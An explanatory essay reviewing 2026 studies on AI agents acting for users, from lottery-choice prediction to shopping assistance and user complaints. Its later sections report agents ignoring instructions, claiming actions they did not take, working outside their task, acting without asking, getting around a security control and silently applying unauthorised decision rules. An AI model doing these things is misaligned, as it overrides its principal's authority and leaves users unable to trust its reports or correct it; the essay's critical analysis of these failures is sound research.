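Ana can let her agent learn from her past bookings, or she can write down what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two approaches in an experiment with 267 American adults. Participants chose between two lotteries at a time, such as a certain payment and a chance of a larger one, and language models then tried to predict their choices from new pairs.

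Each participant began by choosing between two lotteries 13 times. Two of the choices were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or worth far more on average. Five were hard, mostly because the lotteries were worth nearly the same. The other six tested for the Allais pattern, in which people's choices contradict expected utility theory. Participants could look back at these choices while they wrote instructions for an AI agent in their own words. They then made 13 choices from new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these later choices to score the agents.

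Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each participant, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only the 13 choices and the other saw only the written instructions. Participants had a reason to write good instructions, since the lottery that decided their bonus could be one that an agent had picked for them. The match rate is the share of a person's new choices that an agent predicted correctly:

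| What the agent knew about the person | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between using past choices and using instructions is statistically reliable but less than half a choice in 13. Two past choices were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with instructions, provided they were hard or tested for the Allais pattern. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

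A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75%, so Claude was no better at learning from choices, though unlike the economic model it can also read instructions.

### Why the instructions did worse

The instructions that Claude wrote from people's choices worked almost as well as the choices themselves, so these preferences can be put into words. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,550 characters, compared with 240 for the participants' own. Claude also used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while participants favoured "highest" and "chance".

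Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results overall, but the instructions GPT wrote from people's choices scored only 71%, no better than the participants' own. GPT scored 74% when it used Claude's instructions instead, so the weakness was in the instructions GPT had written. An agent that summarises a person's choices may therefore lose some of the information in them.

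One advantage of a summary over a list of choices is that the principal can read and correct it. But people may approve a summary that predicts them badly. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents to represent them on questions about home energy, such as when to charge an electric car. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey, and the person then corrected and tested it in an interview. Most came to think their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could.

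Fell then put the same new questions to each person and their agent separately. Their answers agreed only some of the time, and the agents were more decisive and more alike than the people. Fell argues that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much. A study of twelve people can't show how common this is, but the result is a reason to test a description on new choices even after the principal has approved it.

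### Who did better with which agent

In the lottery experiment, 46% of participants got a better match from their choices and 28% from their instructions. The rest got the same match from both. People who never showed the Allais pattern or a related one got about equally good matches from both. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for instructions but only 2.6 for choices.

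Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of them may instead have chosen more carelessly, which would explain why both agents did worse, but not why performance dropped more for the agent given instructions.

The experiment also asked participants to pick one of the two agents to choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which is not reliably better than chance. Most participants picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Their expectations were often wrong, but they had still decided for themselves which agent to use. If Ana tells her agent to follow her written instructions, a developer who knows that her bookings would predict her choices slightly better can tell her so, but should not switch the agent to using them without asking her.

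When an agent had both a person's choices and their instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Two people who give their agents the same information could therefore get different purchases if they use different companies' models. The instructions in this experiment were mostly descriptions of taste, so an agent could reasonably treat them as evidence and sometimes set them aside, but it could not reasonably do the same with a limit such as "never spend more than 200".

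### What a match rate of 74% means

The better agent picked the same lottery as the person 74% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent picking at random. With no information about the person, Claude still scored 65%, because it could guess what most people would choose. So of the better agent's 24-point gain over chance, 15 points came from general knowledge of what people choose and only 9 from the person's own choices.

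The average also includes the two easy questions, on which the agent that saw people's choices was right 99% of the time. It was less accurate on the questions where people differ, scoring 69% on the hard questions and 70% on those about the Allais pattern.

No agent could score 100% on questions like these, because people do not always repeat their choices. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed an experiment in which 142 people chose from the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice, about two weeks apart. On average, they reversed 29% of their choices, and most earlier studies found rates between 20% and 30%. The group's overall preference was much more stable, with the more popular lottery staying the same in 87 of the 91 pairs. This helps explain how an agent can do fairly well by guessing what most people would choose.

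These people repeated their earlier choices 71% of the time, but that doesn't show that an agent with a match rate of 74% knows people as well as they know themselves. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because the experiments used different lotteries and Ellis and Huang's participants made all their choices in one session. A good predictor should also match a person's choices more often than she repeats them. Suppose Ana takes the safer of two lotteries 80% of the time, more or less at random. She will make the same choice twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always picks the safer lottery will match her 80% of the time.

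If people's choices vary at random in this way, a repeat rate of 71% implies that the best possible match rate is between 71% and 82%. It would be 71% if people were certain about some pairs and chose between the options in the rest with equal probability, and 82% if they favored one option equally strongly in every pair. A score of 74% on lotteries like these could therefore be close to the best possible or leave room for improvement.

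A match rate also counts all mistakes equally. If Ana would happily take either lottery, picking the wrong one does her little harm, and many mistakes on hard questions may be of this kind. Others may do more harm, because a choice can be hard and still matter a great deal, such as the choice between a career in medicine and one in philosophy.

If an agent with this match rate buys without asking, Ana gets the wrong thing about one time in four. If a trip involves five decisions that are as hard to predict as these, and the agent's mistakes are independent, it will get all five right on only 22% of trips.

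Ana's agent can usually ask her first, unlike a doctor with an unconscious patient. If 26% of its purchases are mistakes, it should ask whenever the harm of interrupting her is less than about a quarter of the harm of a mistake. Asking only about the hard choices would be better still. The experiment doesn't show whether agents can identify those choices, because it required them to pick a lottery every time.

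### Questions that a ranking does not settle

Sometimes an agent should make no prediction. Suppose Ana ranks four extras for a trip in this order: a desk on the train, a quiet hotel room, a late checkout and breakfast. If one package includes the desk and the late checkout, and another includes the quiet room and breakfast, her ranking favours the first, because she ranks the desk above the quiet room and the late checkout above breakfast. But if the desk comes with breakfast and the quiet room with the late checkout, her ranking does not show which package she would prefer.

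Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put questions of both kinds to four models. The models did much worse when the ranking left the answer open, and in several tests they almost never said that it was open. Given two bundles like Ana's second pair, all four nearly always chose the one with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Only a few answers mentioned that this rule was an assumption. The researchers marked those answers wrong too, but counting them as correct made almost no difference.

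The models also made mistakes when they had only some of a person's comparisons. Suppose Ana has said that she prefers the train to the coach, the train to the ferry and the flight to the coach. These comparisons don't rank the train against the flight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ranked such pairs anyway, sometimes by counting how many other options each one beat, which would favour the train by two to one. GPT-5.2 and the open model gpt-oss-120b tended to stop looking too early and report that two options could not be compared when a chain of other comparisons connected them.

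Hosseini and colleagues tried several remedies. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 then also chose it for some questions that the comparisons did answer. Letting the models write programs removed their mistakes with long rankings but not the hidden assumption, because they wrote the best-item rule into the programs. Telling the models not to make assumptions did not work reliably either.

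An agent that makes this assumption can go beyond what its principal has authorised, even if the principal likes the result. If Ana tells it to buy whichever package she ranks higher, and she ranks neither higher, her instruction doesn't cover the case. If the agent buys the desk and breakfast anyway, it is applying its own rule about how much the best item should count. Ana could have allowed this by telling it to use its judgement, but she didn't. Because the agent doesn't mention the rule, she can't object to it and will probably assume that the agent followed her ranking.

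### Helping someone who does not know what she wants

Someone shopping for an unfamiliar product may not know enough to have a preference. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. She can tell an agent her size and budget, but not how deep she wants the tread until someone explains that it affects where she can walk safely.

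The researchers therefore distinguish features by what a shopper needs before she can form a preference. She can state a preference about price when asked. She may need to see examples before she knows whether she wants sequins, and she may need an explanation to choose between viscose and lyocell, two similar fabrics. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study did not test whether these new preferences lasted.

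Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which agents help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each shopper represents a real person, and the right answer is an item that person later bought or rated highly. A language model plays the shopper, who knows only a few of her preferences at first and discovers others when the agent asks the right question, or shows or explains the right thing. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the right item.

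The agents' best scores were 56% for clothes (by GPT-5.2), 46% for films and 20% for books. These scores are not comparable with the 74% on the lotteries, because the clothing catalogue alone contains more than 37,000 items, and picking at random from several hundred search results succeeded about 1% of the time.

A better comparison is with the same models when they knew all the shopper's preferences from the start. With that knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it had to help the shopper discover her preferences. The models could search well, but they were poor at helping shoppers work out what to search for. They asked many questions and typically gave no explanations. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. Even when GPT-5.2's five recommendations included the right piece of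 clothing, the shopper sometimes picked another, because she had not learned enough to tell the items apart or the agent had described them badly.

Two of the models did worse in all three categories when they could also see what the person had bought or rated before. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, fell from 42% to 34% on clothes. It also uncovered fewer of the shoppers' preferences for clothes in conversation, perhaps because it relied on their history instead.

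CoShop makes the agent's job easier than it would be with real people, because each simulated shopper has a fixed preference about every feature. She will discover the same preference about a fabric even if the agent describes it misleadingly. An agent could change what a real shopper wants, so a high score on CoShop would not show that the agent had helped her make up her own mind. The models tested on CoShop and by Hosseini and colleagues are also no longer the newest, and current ones may do better on both tests.

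### What users complain about

An agent can choose what its principal would have chosen and still handle the job badly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks. With the help of a language model they found 6,623 examples, which they sorted into 23 kinds. These are some of them:

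| What the agent did | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Kept running without getting anywhere | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from an agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside its task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Many of the posts came from programmers, and people are more likely to write about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

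Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short stories about these failures and rated them. The more serious they thought a type of failure was, the harder they expected it to be to notice. The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included taking a serious step without asking and getting around a security control. The survey did not test whether users would notice these failures in practice.

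If they are right, an agent should be careful about inferring a person's preferences from a lack of complaints. Suppose Ana's agent shares her passport details with a hotel that didn't need them, and she never finds out. If the agent treats her silence as approval, it will conclude that she doesn't mind.

People can also object to what an agent did when they are fairly happy with the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, it wrote and sent an e-mail to a professor. The students rated the result 3.7 out of 5 for success, but their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. All 20 brought up that it had sent the message without asking.

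They were much less concerned when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to hand in, though the researchers had classed this as the highest-stakes task. The agent only reported what it had found, and the student could check that before acting. The e-mail also got the lowest score for success, so part of the discomfort with it may have been about quality.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". People can feel it even when, on an ordinary understanding of their instructions, the agent had permission to act. One student admitted having told the agent to send the e-mail once it was written, but still thought it should have let a person review the message first. To avoid such regret, an agent may need to ask again before a step that its principal can't undo, even if she has already told it to go ahead.

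### Whether people would accept the agent's decision

All the scores in these experiments measure agreement. Ellis and Huang compared an agent's picks with people's own, and CoShop compares a simulated shopper's final pick with what a real person had bought or liked. Shimizu and colleagues tried to learn how far each person would let an agent go without asking, and measured how well they predicted people's answers. What their system learned about a person's limits for buying clothes did not carry over to booking hotels, or vice versa. None of these studies showed people what an agent had decided for them, explained the reasons, and asked whether they accepted the decision.

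The experiment with standing rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* came closer. At the end, participants marked each action the agent had taken as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. But they did not assess the agent's reasons for those actions.

The newest study to separate decisions from reasons is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026). They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States, then showed them three AI advisers discussing eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who cared more about kindness than achievement, the advisers would say:

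- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because you will be a better friend if you don't overstretch yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. The adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour received 40% of the choices. The adviser that matched both their values and the decision received 31%, and the one that matched only the decision received 29%.

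This is some evidence that people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its conclusions. But Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured, instead of asking people what they would do. Someone who puts kindness first might still stay at home to prepare, so the adviser classed as disagreeing with her may have recommended what she wanted.

The participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or choosing between job candidates. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them. Those who let an adviser act chose the three about equally often, so sharing their reasons no longer gave an adviser an advantage. But participants had not seen how any adviser would handle the new tasks, so they were deciding whom to trust with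 an unknown decision rather than accepting a decision after seeing it and its grounds.

Researchers could test this directly by extending the lottery experiment. An agent would pick a lottery for each participant, with real money at stake, and the participant could keep or reverse the pick. One group would see only the pick. A second would also see the agent's actual reasons, for example that the participant had avoided any risk of getting nothing in most of their earlier choices. A third would see the pick with plausible reasons that had played no part in it. The third group matters because, as Park and colleagues note, explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it is correct. If participants kept just as many picks when the reasons were invented, their acceptance would be poor evidence that the agent had chosen for reasons they shared.
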